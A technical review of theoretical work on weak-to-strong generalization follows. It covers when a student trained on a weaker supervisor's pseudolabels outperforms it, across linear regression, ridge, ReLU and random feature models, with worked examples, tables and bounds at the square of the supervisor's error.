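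Wu and Sahai remark that a student with the same features as its supervisor gains nothing in their model. The scaling calculation is consistent with this for moderate numbers of pseudolabels. If our student had the supervisor's values of *p*, *q* and *r* and trained on *n* pseudolabels, its ratio of survival to contamination would be proportional to *n*^(−0.2), which is worse than the supervisor's *n*^(−0.1). But the student would have the better ratio once *u* is above 1.2, so the remark may not hold for much larger numbers of pseudolabels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds a gain for two models matched in this way, but the task there is to predict numbers.

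The truth must also lie along a single favoured direction. Suppose the right answer were instead the sign of 0.8 times a favoured feature plus 0.6 times an ordinary one, with both scaled to have variance 1. A student that learnt the favoured feature perfectly and nothing about the other would have an accuracy of

1/2 + (1/π) arctan(0.8/0.6) ≈ 80%.

More pseudolabels would not help much, because the ordinary feature's signal is lost among hundreds of millions of features. Many real tasks also have a main pattern that covers most cases and exceptions that depend on rare details.

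The basic mechanism depends on inputs overlapping very little in their ordinary features, and probably less on the normal distributions. Xue and colleagues prove their result for a much wider class of distributions, including all bounded features in their main overparameterized example. However, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is benign can differ greatly between normal and other data when training minimizes the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares.

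Even with a broader choice of distributions, the student would still be a linear model on fixed features. Medvedev et al. (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study another large family of such models and prove that a student cannot reach a small error when its supervisor is barely better than chance. This seems to conflict with Wu and Sahai's result.

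## How too many weak labels can remove the gain

Wu and Sahai conjecture that their student would begin to copy its supervisor given enough pseudolabels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves this for linear regression, where the student and supervisor are both minimum-norm solutions on the same features. The student can still outperform its supervisor, but only if the number of pseudolabels, *m*, is in the right range.

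### Projecting the supervisor's weights

The smallest weights that reproduce the pseudolabels are a projection of the supervisor's weights onto the inputs the student has seen. Suppose there are two independent features, the first typically of size 3 and the second of size 1. The true weights are (1, 0) and the supervisor's are (1, 1), so its second weight is wrong. The student sees one input, (3, 1), with the pseudolabel 4. The smallest weights that fit are (1.2, 0.4). The supervisor's squared error is 1, and the student's is

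9 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.4² = 0.52.

If the true weights had been (1, 1), the supervisor would have been perfect and the student's error would have been 0.72. In both cases, a second pseudolabel on a different input would set the student's weights to (1, 1), and the student would copy the supervisor.

With *p* features, the student copies the supervisor exactly once the number of pseudolabels, *m*, reaches *p*. With fewer pseudolabels, it keeps on average only a share of each of the supervisor's weights. The shares add up to *m* and are larger for features with higher variance. For example, with 400 features, where feature *i* has variance *i*^(−2.2), and 34 pseudolabels, the student keeps about 99.9% of the supervisor's weight on the first feature, 88% on the tenth and 4% on the hundredth. Shrinking the weights on low-variance features can help if those weights are mostly noise, but with too few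 pseudolabels the student also loses much of what the supervisor got right.

The features must differ in variance for this to work. If they all have the same variance, the student's expected error is

(m/p) × supervisor's error + (1 − m/p) × error of always predicting zero.

The student then gains only if the supervisor is worse than a model that always predicts zero.

A gain also requires noise in the supervisor's own training labels. Without it, the supervisor's weights are a projection of the true weights, so anything the student drops is signal on average. The student's expected error is then the supervisor's error *plus* the disagreement between them, whereas the theorem of Charikar and colleagues subtracts the disagreement.

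### Thresholds for the number of pseudolabels

The main theorem assumes that the variance of feature *i* is *i*^(−α), with α between 1 and about 2.41. A larger α means that the variances fall faster. The true weights are random and equally large on average, and the supervisor has *n* noisy labels, where *n* is a fixed fraction of *p*. As *p* grows:

- If *m* is a fixed share of *p* and α is at most 2, the student gains for every share below 1.
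- If *m* is a fixed share of *p* and α is above 2, it gains only when that share exceeds a critical value.
- If *m* stays fixed and α is below 2, then at low noise a single pseudolabel makes the student worse than its supervisor, but a large enough number produces a gain.
- If *m* stays fixed and α is above 2, no number of pseudolabels produces a gain at low noise.

In the third case, the threshold rises as the noise falls, because there is less noise to remove and the student must keep more of the signal. At α = 1.8, halving the noise variance multiplies the threshold by about 2.4.

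The change at α = 2 comes from a side effect of the projection. When *m* is large but *p* is much larger, the student's error approaches α − 1 times the supervisor's, which is 80% of it at α = 1.8 and 120% at α = 2.2. The supervisor's noise is spread over many weak features, and the student has too few labels to learn their weights. But those features still contribute to the pseudolabels, which the student has to fit exactly. If the feature variances fall slowly, many weak features can absorb this contribution with little effect on new inputs, as the private features of the memorized film reviews did, but if the variances fall quickly, more of it distorts the weights on strong features.

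One of the paper's numerical cases has 400 features, 200 labels for the supervisor, α = 2.2 and a noise variance of 0.5. A large-size approximation puts the supervisor's squared error at about 1.02 and the student's at:

| Pseudolabels | Student's squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 |
| 34 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 1.02 |

The errors in the table are estimates, not figures from the paper. The paper's formula predicts that the gain begins at *m* ≈ 33.6, and in 1,000 simulated runs it began at about 38.4. The best student removes only about 15% of the supervisor's error. With too many pseudolabels, the student loses this gain but does no worse than its supervisor, because at worst it copies the supervisor.

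When the noise variance is 2, the improving range splits in two. The formula predicts a gain for up to 3 pseudolabels, a loss for 4 to 28, and a gain again for 29 to 399. The simulations agree closely, with the gain changing sign at about 2.5 and 29.1 pseudolabels. However, this supervisor would not be useful in practice, because its error is about 4.1, while always predicting zero would give about 1.5. A student with only a few pseudolabels has small weights, so it gains partly by predicting values closer to zero. Even with 100 pseudolabels, the student's error is about 3.4.

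### When the student has more features

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* also studies a student with more features than its supervisor. Each feature is a fixed random mixture of *p* input coordinates, and the right answer depends only on a small group of high-variance coordinates. The supervisor has unlimited noise-free labels, so all its errors come from having too few features.

The main numerical example has 400 coordinates, 20 of which matter for the right answer. The supervisor has 16 features and the student has 320. The theorem predicts a gain when the number of pseudolabels, *m*, is between about 45 and 143, and again when it is above about 650. Between these ranges, when *m* is close to 320, the student can only just fit its labels and its error rises sharply. Above 650, more pseudolabels never remove the gain, because 320 features can't reproduce every linear function of 400 coordinates.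 The student copies its supervisor only if *m* and the student's number of features both exceed 400.

The number of pseudolabels or the number of features, whichever is smaller, limits how much of the supervisor's error the student can reproduce. The smaller number has to be large enough for the student to learn the signal, but small enough to exclude some of the error. Increasing the larger number only makes the student's estimates more precise. With 200 pseudolabels, for instance, the student outperforms its supervisor if it has between about 26 and 94 features. It does so again above 430 features, where there are fewer pseudolabels than features. If either number is below 20, the student is always worse than its supervisor.

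This version requires the student to have more features than the supervisor, so the result for equally capable models does not apply. Simulations matched the predictions well except when the number of pseudolabels was close to the number of features.

### A student that learns its own features

Both models above are linear in fixed features, but *From Linear to Nonlinear* uses a nonlinear student. Its supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch of an image. The student has two layers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Each input has two patches with signals and one with noise. An easy signal always points in the same direction for a given class, but a hard signal can appear with either sign. The linear supervisor can't learn hard signals because the two signs cancel out, while the student can use separate units for each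 sign. The supervisor is almost always right when an easy signal is present and does no better than chance when both signals are hard.

When data are scarce, the student fits every pseudolabel, mostly by memorizing noise. Whether it has also learnt the hard signal depends on

R = m × b² × ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d),

where *b* is the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, ‖ν‖ is the length of the hard signal, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *d* is the number of coordinates in each patch. If R is above a certain constant, overfitting is benign and the student's error is close to zero. If R is below another constant, overfitting is harmful, and the error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. Halving *b* means that the student needs four times as many pseudolabels, and halving the length of the hard signal means that it needs 16 times as many.

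In the paper's simulation, *d* = 2,000, σ = 0.1, ‖ν‖ = 0.35 and *b* = 0.3, with another 30% of inputs hard-only. The supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%. The student did about as well as its supervisor with 75 pseudolabels (R ≈ 0.5) and better with 2,000 (R ≈ 13.5). The theorem doesn't prove that harmful overfitting makes a student worse than its supervisor. Its lower bound on the student's error here is 3.6%, well below the supervisor's 14.9%.

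When data are abundant, the student learns both signals before it memorizes the noise. The paper proves that, at some early point in training, the student gives the right answer on every training input, including those with wrong pseudolabels, and has a very low error on new inputs. In a simulation with 20,000 pseudolabels, the student was nearly perfect at this stage, although it agreed with only about 85% of the pseudolabels. Further training then lowered its accuracy towards the supervisor's. The paper explains this decline only informally, without a proof. Examples that the student already fits have little effect on further updates, so the wrong labels begin to dominate those updates. A larger dataset can therefore still produce a good student, but only if training stops early enough.

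The paper also reports an experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each input was a pair of digits that were both even or both odd, and the task was to say which. To create hard signals, the researchers dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, and they replaced the border of each image with noise. The supervisor was a small network with one hidden layer, so it was not linear as in the theory. The average accuracies over five runs, in percent, were:

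| Pseudolabels | Supervisor | Student | Student's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 2.7 |
| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 1.2 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts, but five runs are too few to be sure of the fall. The gain at 1,000 pseudolabels is clear. The drop from there to 2,500 is about 1.7 points, which is less than two standard errors if the runs are independent. All the students trained for 300 epochs, so the table does not show whether those with the most data would have done better if they had stopped earlier.

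### Adding a penalty to the student

Another way to keep the student from copying its supervisor is to penalize large weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. In its setup, both models are linear and all features have the same variance.

Suppose the supervisor has four times as many labels as features, and the noise in its labels has the same variance as the right answers. If we scale that variance to 1 and leave out noise in the test labels, a supervisor with no penalty has a squared error of about 0.33. A student with unlimited pseudolabels and a penalty λ divides each of the supervisor's weights by 1 + λ. With λ = ⅓ the student keeps three-quarters of each weight, and its error is

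0.25² × 1 + 0.75² × 0.33 ≈ 0.25.

The supervisor fitted too much noise, and the student partly corrects this by shrinking the weights. But a supervisor with the best penalty would have had an error of about 0.24, and this student couldn't have improved on it. Moniri and Hassani prove that if the supervisor's penalty is at or above its best value, the student can't outperform the supervisor with any ridge penalty.

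If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the result depends on the number of pseudolabels. A student with more pseudolabels than features gains whenever its penalty is positive and small enough. An overparameterized student may need a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. In one of their settings, the student has 500 features and 416 pseudolabels. For a supervisor with no penalty, their error formula implies three cases:

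- If the supervisor's error is below about 0.54, the student can't gain.
- If it is between 0.54 and 1, the student gains only with a suitable penalty.
- If it is above 1, the student can gain even without a penalty, because always predicting zero would already beat the supervisor.

The inequality printed in their theorem points the other way and appears to be a misprint.

Moniri and Hassani also consider a student whose penalty is lighter along a direction learnt in pretraining. If that direction is close enough to the true weights, it gives the student information about the task that the supervisor lacks, and the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible penalty.

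### How far the two accounts conflict

Moniri and Hassani argue that an overparameterized student loses information and therefore needs more regularization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* argues that the lost information may be mostly noise, in which case losing it helps. The two sets of theorems are compatible because Moniri and Hassani assume features of equal variance. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* agrees that in that case a student without a penalty gains nothing, unless the supervisor is worse than always predicting zero. However, its results contradict the general claim that overparameterization without a penalty is harmful.

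In both explanations, the supervisor has fitted noise that a suitable penalty would have removed. With random true weights of equal average size, ridge regression with the right penalty is the best linear estimate from the supervisor's labels, so a student that only projects or shrinks the supervisor's weights cannot improve on it. Giving the supervisor and student the same training rule therefore leaves the supervisor's weakness in place, and the student's correction comes from a limited number of pseudolabels instead of a penalty.

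This makes both results less encouraging for someone who can retrain the supervisor, since choosing the supervisor's penalty well would make this kind of student unnecessary. They are more relevant when the supervisor is a fixed model or a person. It is also unclear which correction works better when features differ in variance. One could add a ridge penalty to the student in the power-law model and see whether the student's best number of pseudolabels changes.

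### Evidence from language models

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites an experiment on language models to support the upper end of its range. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text. In *distillation*, a student model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by matching the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible token. The students saw no correct labels during training. The researchers then measured the cross-entropy of both student and teacher on real text, which compares their predictions with the actual next tokens.

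Students sometimes reached a lower cross-entropy than their smaller supervisors. This happened with supervisors of up to 2.72 billion parameters when the student had enough training compute. In one set of runs, the training text ranged from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. The larger students first overtook their supervisors, but with enough tokens their cross-entropy rose until it matched the supervisor's.

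Busbridge and colleagues explain that a larger student can represent the supervisor's function, so it eventually reproduces that function given enough of the supervisor's outputs. They add that this does not explain why the student does better before that point. Their result is good evidence that more pseudolabels can remove a gain in real language models, but much weaker evidence for the linear theory's account of the gain.

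The experimental results don't match the linear threshold if we take *p* to be the number of parameters. In the first linear model, a student with at least *p* pseudolabels should copy its supervisor. Most of the students in these experiments had several times more tokens than parameters, and some still did better than their supervisors. The number of parameters may be the wrong measure of *p* for a neural network, but the theory has no other measure.

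The experiment also can't separate the effect of more pseudolabels from the effect of longer training. In the linear model, the student trains to convergence for every value of *m*. A language model that receives more tokens also takes more training steps, so stopping too late could produce the same curve, as in the two-layer network. The training also included a small penalty on the weights. Researchers could separate these explanations by training students on different amounts of pseudolabelled text for the same number of steps, then continuing every run until the student stops changing. If the number of pseudolabels matters in itself, students with less text should keep their advantage after they converge.

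## A lower bound at the square of the supervisor's error

Medvedev et al. separate training time from the amount of data by giving the student unlimited pseudolabels. The student and supervisor are the same kind of network and differ only in width. If the student trains indefinitely, it copies the supervisor, but if it stops at the right moment, its error can be far lower than the supervisor's. When error is measured by squared loss, the student's error is still at least on the order of the square of the supervisor's, whatever the stopping time.

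### A wide student and a narrow supervisor

Both networks are *random feature models*. Each hidden unit applies a simple function, such as ReLU, to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network's prediction is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The weights inside the units are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights.

The supervisor has *m* hidden units and unlimited correct labels, so it finds the best output weights for those units and makes errors only because it has too few of them. The student has infinitely many units, drawn from the same distribution. Its output weights start at zero, and gradient descent with very small steps fits them to the supervisor's predictions.

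The theorem of Charikar and colleagues does not guarantee a gain here, because the student can represent everything the supervisor can. Any gain has to come from early stopping.

All errors in this section are squared errors, scaled so that the average square of the right answers is 1. A model that always predicts zero therefore has an error of 1.

### Learning the truth before the mistakes

We can write a function of the inputs as a sum of components, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. For ReLU networks whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the components are *spherical harmonics*, which have degrees 0, 1, 2 and so on. Components of higher degree oscillate faster as we move across the sphere. Gradient descent learns each component at its own rate λ. After training time *t*, the student has reproduced a share

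1 − e^(−λt)

of that component in the supervisor's predictions. With *d* inputs, learning a component of degree *k* takes a time of order *d*^(*k*+1), so the student learns low degrees long before high ones.

Now suppose the truth contains only low-degree components. Each of the supervisor's hidden units mixes components of many degrees. The supervisor combines its units to best approximate the truth, but with only *m* units, the high-degree parts don't fully cancel. Its predictions therefore contain spurious high-degree components, which the student learns after the low-degree ones.

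For example, let the truth be a single component with rate 1. The supervisor predicts 0.9 of it and adds spurious components with rate 0.01 and a total average square of 0.09. Its error is 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.10. The student's error depends on when it stops:

| Training time | Share learnt of the supervisor's true component | Share learnt of its spurious components | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
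| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0115 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 7% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 100% | 18% | 0.013 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

When training stops at the best time, the student's error is about a tenth of the supervisor's. It stays just above 0.01 because the supervisor's predictions contain only 0.9 of the truth, and early stopping can't restore the missing tenth.

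The gain depends on the student learning the truth before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. If the truth had a rate of 0.01 and the mistakes had a rate of 1, the student would learn the mistakes first. Medvedev et al. therefore assume that the truth lies in the components that the student learns fastest. The harder part of their argument is proving that most of the supervisor's error lies outside those components.

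### Upper bounds on the student's error

Medvedev et al. prove three main upper bounds, where *L* is the supervisor's error:

- *ReLU networks.* The truth is an even polynomial of degree at most *k*, possibly with a linear function added, and the supervisor has at least of the order of *d*^(2*k*) units. With a suitable stopping time, the student's error divided by *L* is at most of the order of 1/√*m*, up to logarithmic factors. If *d* is above 200 and a further assumption called Gaussian universality holds, the student's error is at most of the order of *L*^1.49.
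- *Linear networks.* The truth depends on *k* inputs with variance 1, and the many other inputs have low variance. For a particular choice of that variance and of *m*, the student's error is at most of the order of *kL*², again up to logarithmic factors.
- *Linear networks whose supervisor does not improve with size.* The truth is a single input, and the variance of the others is chosen so that *L* stays roughly constant as the network grows. The student's error is at most 100*L*².

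The third result is closer to practice, where supervisors have substantial errors, but its constant is too large to be of much use, since it guarantees a gain only if *L* is below 0.01. The first result's condition on the number of units is also demanding, since *d*^(2*k*) is about a million for a polynomial of degree two in 32 inputs.

Their simulations used much smaller supervisors. In the ReLU simulations, the truth was a linear function of 32 inputs, the student had 16,384 units, and the supervisors had 16 to 256. The student's lowest error closely followed 1.18*L*^1.85, which is about 0.33 when the supervisor's error *L* is 0.5. In the linear networks of the second result, with supervisors of 128 to 4,096 units, it followed 1.12*L*^2.03. By a rough calculation, the 4,096-unit supervisor had an error of about 0.015, the square of which is about 0.0002. In both cases the researchers chose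 the best stopping time by comparing the student with the truth, and the gain disappeared when training continued.

### Why the square appears

A supervisor with the best possible output weights cannot improve by making all its predictions larger or smaller. This determines how much of the truth its predictions contain. They consist of 1 − *L* times the truth plus an unrelated part whose average square is *L*(1 − *L*). In the example above, *L* was 0.1, so these values were 0.9 and 0.09. The two sources of error add up to *L*:

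L² + L(1 − L) = L.

A student that removed all of the unrelated part would predict (1 − *L*) times the truth, so its error would be *L*². This happened in the earlier example from Xue and colleagues, where the supervisor's error was 0.40 and the student's was 0.16.

The exact bound of Medvedev et al. is slightly lower, because a student can sometimes gain by keeping a little of the unrelated part. They prove that

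student's error ≥ ¼ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾ L².

| Supervisor's error *L* | Clean floor, *L*² | Exact bound of Medvedev et al. | Largest share of the error removed at the clean floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.646 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.191 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0092 | 90% |

The table shows why this method cannot boost a barely useful supervisor. At *L* = 0.9, the supervisor's predictions contain only a tenth of the truth. Even if the student removes everything else, its predictions are ten times too small. Training doesn't reward enlarging them, since that would increase the disagreement with the supervisor. The student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does too. The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound, but that bound can fall to zero if the student disagrees enough, while this one holds for any amount of disagreement.

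The limit comes from the training rule, and the labels may contain more information than the student uses. Suppose that, at *L* = 0.9, the student learns all of the supervisor's true component and 5% of the unrelated part. Its error is 0.81. If we multiplied its predictions by ten, the error would fall to about 0.02. To choose the factor of ten, we would need to know how widely the right answers vary, but that is much less than knowing the answers themselves.

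### The geometric proof

Medvedev et al. require both models to be *shrinkage optimal*, meaning that multiplying all of a model's predictions by a number between 0 and 1 would not bring them closer to the labels it trained on. A model trained by gradient descent from zero has this property no matter when training stops.

If we treat functions as points, with the root of the squared error as the distance between them, this condition has a simple meaning. The model must lie inside the ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to its labels. The proof uses two such balls, one for each model:

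1. Let *s*² be the average square of the supervisor's predictions. The supervisor lies in the ball between zero and the truth, so *s*² ≤ 1 − *L*.
2. The student lies in the ball between zero and the supervisor. The radius of this ball is *s*/2, and its centre is at a distance of √((1 + *L*)/2 − *s*²/4) from the truth.
3. The student can be no closer to the truth than the nearest point of its ball, so the root of its error is at least that distance minus the radius. The difference is smallest when *s*² = 1 − *L*, which gives the exact bound.

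For a two-dimensional example with *L* = 0.5, let the truth be (1, 0) and the supervisor (0.5, 0.5). A student that drops the second coordinate is at (0.5, 0), with an error of 0.25, which is the clean floor. The point in the ball nearest the truth is about (0.585, 0.138), with an error of 0.191. To reach it, the student would need a fast-learnt component that mixes the truth with the supervisor's particular mistake in the right proportion, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

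A weaker lower bound holds for a chain of students, each trained on the predictions of the one before. No student's predictions can have a larger average square than the original supervisor's, which is at most 1 − *L*. Every student's predictions are therefore at a distance of at least 1 − √(1 − *L*) from the truth. The student's error is at least the square of this distance, which is about 0.47 when *L* = 0.9 and never below *L*²/4. The argument doesn't show that any chain reaches this bound.

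### A two-step derivation of the clean floor

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study the same two networks and obtain *L*² without the factor of ¾. They use a *deterministic equivalent*, a formula that the errors should approach in large networks regardless of the supervisor's random weights.

Let λ_j be the rate at which the student learns component *j*. The formula depends on a number ν that solves

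Σ λ_j/(λ_j + ν) = m.

On average, the supervisor misses a share *q_j* = ν/(λ_j + ν) of component *j*. Suppose there are 10 components with rate 1 and 1,000 with rate 0.01, and the supervisor has 100 units. Then ν = 0.1, and the supervisor misses about 9% of each component in the first group and 91% of each in the second.

Let *b_j*² be the share of the truth's average square that lies in component *j*, so that these shares add up to 1. The two errors are

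supervisor's error = Σ b_j² q_j

student's error = Σ b_j² [q_j + (1 − q_j)e^(−λ_j t)]² + variance.

The sum in the second line is the squared *bias*, the error of the average student over all random choices of the supervisor's units. For each component, it combines what the supervisor missed with what the student has not yet learnt. The *variance* is how much individual students differ from that average, because each learns its own supervisor's mistakes. Bias falls during training and variance rises, so the best time to stop is partway through.

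The lower bound takes two steps:

1. Drop the variance and the exponential terms. Neither can be negative, so the student's error is at least Σ *b_j*² *q_j*².
2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With weights that add up to 1, it says that the average of the squares is at least the square of the average. So Σ *b_j*² *q_j*² ≥ (Σ *b_j*² *q_j*)², which is the square of the supervisor's error.

The second step is an equality if the supervisor misses the same share of every component of the truth. Suppose instead that the truth is split equally between two components, and the supervisor misses 10% of one and 30% of the other. The supervisor's error is 0.20, so the floor is 0.04, but the average of the squares is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, and no stopping time could bring this student's error below that.

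### Reaching the floor with a single degree

All spherical harmonics of one degree have the same learning rate, so a truth of a single degree makes the second step exact. The only remaining step is to find a stopping time at which the exponential terms and the variance are both small, and Oliveira and Paquette prove that one exists. With *m* = *d*^α units and a truth of degree *k*, the supervisor's error is of the order of *d*^(−(α−*k*)) when α is above *k*, and a student stopped at the right time has an error of the order of the square of the supervisor's. With 100 inputs and a million units, α is 3. For a truth of degree two, the supervisor's error is then 1/100 and the student's is 1/10,000, ignoring constant factors.

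This improves considerably on the earlier upper bound. When Oliveira and Paquette evaluate that bound in their setting, it shows a gain only if α is above 2*k*, whereas their formula shows one as soon as α is above *k*. They also find the same quadratic gain for other activation functions, provided the activation function has a component of the same degree as the true function.

The choice of stopping time is fairly forgiving. Take a truth of degree two and *m* = *d*⁵, so that the supervisor's error is of the order of *d*⁻³:

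| The student stops after learning | Order of the student's error |
|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 1 |
| Degree 2 | *d*⁻⁶, the floor |
| Degree 4 | *d*⁻⁵ |
| Degree 6 | *d*⁻³, the same as the supervisor's |

Stopping after degree 4 is too late to reach the lower bound but still gives a large gain. By degree 6, the student has learnt the components at the edge of what the supervisor's units can represent, where most of the supervisor's error lies. Stopping too early is worse, because the student has not yet learnt the true function.

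### Several degrees need several stopping times

A student can miss the floor when the truth has components of different degrees. For example, suppose *m* is still *d*⁵, but the degree-two truth now has an additional small component of degree four, whose average square is of order *d*⁻⁵. The supervisor can represent both components, and a student could reach the floor on either one alone. If the student stops after learning degree two, it misses the small component, which adds about *d*⁻⁵ to its error. If it continues until it has learnt that component, it also copies the supervisor's spurious degree-four components, which again adds about *d*⁻⁵. Oliveira and Paquette prove that no stopping time gives an error of smaller order. The student's error is therefore of order *L*^(5/3), compared with a floor of *d*⁻⁶.

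The gain can also nearly vanish. With *m* = *d*³, the supervisor has too few units to represent degree four. If a degree-four component makes up a share of about 1/*d* of the truth, nearly all of it is missing from the supervisor's predictions, and no student can learn it from them. Supervisor and student both have errors of the order of 1/*d*, so the student improves by at most a constant factor. The supervisor's error still goes to zero as *d* grows, so a low error doesn't guarantee a large gain. The supervisor must also be able to represent every part of the truth. If it can, stopping the student at any point after the highest degree of the truth and before the supervisor's limit reduces the error by at least a factor of the order of *d*^(α−*k*), where *k* is now that highest degree.

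Oliveira and Paquette disclose that they used language models to generate the examples and the last three appendices, which include the proofs for these two mixtures. The orders of magnitude are easy to check by hand because the arguments are simple.

### Where the floor applies

Medvedev et al. prove their lower bound for the actual errors of networks of any size, whereas Oliveira and Paquette prove theirs for the formula. Applying the second bound to real ReLU networks requires *Gaussian universality*, the assumption that the errors would be nearly the same if normally distributed features with the same variances and correlations replaced the real ones. Other researchers have proved versions of this assumption for a single round of training, but it remains unproved here for the second round, which trains on the supervisor's predictions. In simulations with 8, 16 and 28 inputs, the formula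 closely matched the students' errors.

Both bounds concern squared error. A student that predicts one tenth of the true value has a squared error of 0.81 but always gives the right sign, so the lower bound doesn't rule out the near-perfect classifier of Wu and Sahai.

The supervisor's training matters just as much. Suppose a supervisor predicts the truth plus unrelated noise with an average square of 0.5. Its error is 0.5, but a student that removed the noise would have no error. The floor does not apply because this supervisor is not shrinkage optimal. Multiplying its predictions by ⅔ would reduce its error to about 0.33. A supervisor trained on a limited number of noisy labels can easily be like this. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, 2026) reports students that learn at the best possible rate even when the supervisor's error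 doesn't fall with more data.

The condition on the student is broader. It allows any features, any stopping time and several other rules, including ridge regression with unlimited pseudolabels, but it excludes a student that enlarges its predictions after training.

Medvedev et al. stress that the lower bound also applies to students with pretrained features. Pretraining can change which components the student learns first. If those are the components of the target function, the student's error can get much closer to the bound, and the student may improve on its supervisor where one with random features would not. But the bound itself doesn't change, because the student still starts from zero and fits the supervisor's predictions.

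Besides having good features, a pretrained language model can often do a task tolerably well before any fine-tuning. The theorem doesn't cover a student that starts from useful predictions. In the extreme case, such a student could begin with the right answers and stop training immediately, and it would have no error regardless of the supervisor's labels. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, which none of these proofs allow for. Medvedev et al. leave open whether more complex models have a similar limit.

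## Students that converge although their supervisor does not

The floor at the square of the supervisor's error assumes that the supervisor had unlimited correct labels. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen, Misiakiewicz and Mondelli instead train the supervisor on a limited number of noisy labels. They find that a student's error can then approach zero even if more data never makes its supervisor better. (This is a different Wu from the one in Wu and Sahai.)

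### Error as a power of the amount of data

A *scaling law* describes how a model's error changes with its resources. In this section it has the form

error ≈ C × n^(−γ),

where *n* is the number of true labels. With γ = 2/3, eight times as much data divides the error by four. With γ = 0, more data doesn't help. A student whose error is always half its supervisor's has a lower C but the same exponent, while a student with a higher exponent pulls further ahead as *n* grows.

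The supervisor and the student are both random feature models with a ridge penalty on their output weights. The supervisor trains on *n* labels, each equal to the true value plus random noise of variance σ². The student trains on *m* new inputs and the supervisor's raw predictions for them. All errors are squared errors.

Wu and colleagues write the truth as a sum of components, as in the previous section. Component *i* has variance *i*^(−α) in the features, with α above 1, and contributes *i*^(−(1+b)) to the average square of the truth. We can take *b* to be between 0 and 2α. Later components are both harder to learn and less important. A model fits roughly the first *K* of them, where *K* is the smallest of

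- its number of features
- its number of training labels
- (number of labels / penalty)^(1/α).

Width, sample size and regularization therefore all limit the same quantity. If the supervisor has plenty of features, its error is, up to constant factors,

K^(−b) + σ²K/n.

The first term is the *bias*, which comes from the components the supervisor leaves out. The second is the *variance*, which comes from the noise of about σ²/*n* that each fitted component picks up. A supervisor is bias-dominated if *K* is too small and variance-dominated if *K* is too large. The best choice is *K* = *n*^(1/(1+b)), which gives an error of order *n*^(−b/(1+b)). No method can guarantee a faster rate for every truth of this kind.

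Now let a wide student fit the first *k* components, with *k* smaller than *K*. Its error is about

k^(−b) + σ²k/n + (σ²K/n) × (k/m).

The middle term is the supervisor's noise in the components that the student fits. The last term comes from the supervisor's noise in the other components, which acts like fresh label noise of variance σ²*K*/*n*. Fitting *k* components to *m* labels retains a fraction *k*/*m* of it. If *k* is at least *K*, the student inherits variance of the same order as the supervisor's, and the student's exponent can't be better.

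### A supervisor that never improves

When α = 2, *b* = 2 and σ² = 1, a supervisor with far more features than labels and almost no penalty fits its noisy labels exactly, so *K* = *n* and its variance is of order 1 for every *n* (the constant is also 1). With more data, the supervisor has less bias, but it also fits more components and so picks up as much noise as before.

The student should fit *k* = *n*^(1/3) components. With *m* = *n* pseudolabels, a penalty of *n*^(1/3) achieves this, because (*n*/*n*^(1/3))^(1/2) = *n*^(1/3). Rough values are:

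| True labels, *n* | Supervisor's error | Components the student fits | Student's bias | Noise it inherits | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.00125 | 0.005 | 0.00625 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.00025 |

The student's error falls as *n*^(−2/3), the best possible rate, while its supervisor's exponent is zero.

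Limiting the student's width has the same effect as the penalty, and a student with *n*^(1/3) features also reaches the best rate. Limiting the number of pseudolabels does not have this effect, because when *m* = *k* the last term of the formula equals the supervisor's whole variance. Wu and colleagues say in their discussion that a student with little regularization can improve the exponent over a range of sample sizes, but this conflicts with their theorem, which requires *m* to grow faster than *k*. The theorem is consistent with the power-law model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where limiting the pseudolabels changed the error only by a constant factor.

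The student can improve on its supervisor without precise tuning. If the supervisor fits *n*^0.8 components, its error falls as *n*^(−0.2), and a student with enough pseudolabels has a better exponent for any *k* between *n*^0.1 and *n*^0.8. With a million true labels, this range is about 4 to 63,000 components. Wu and colleagues prove that some student can improve the exponent of every variance-dominated supervisor. However, no student can improve the exponent of an optimally tuned supervisor.

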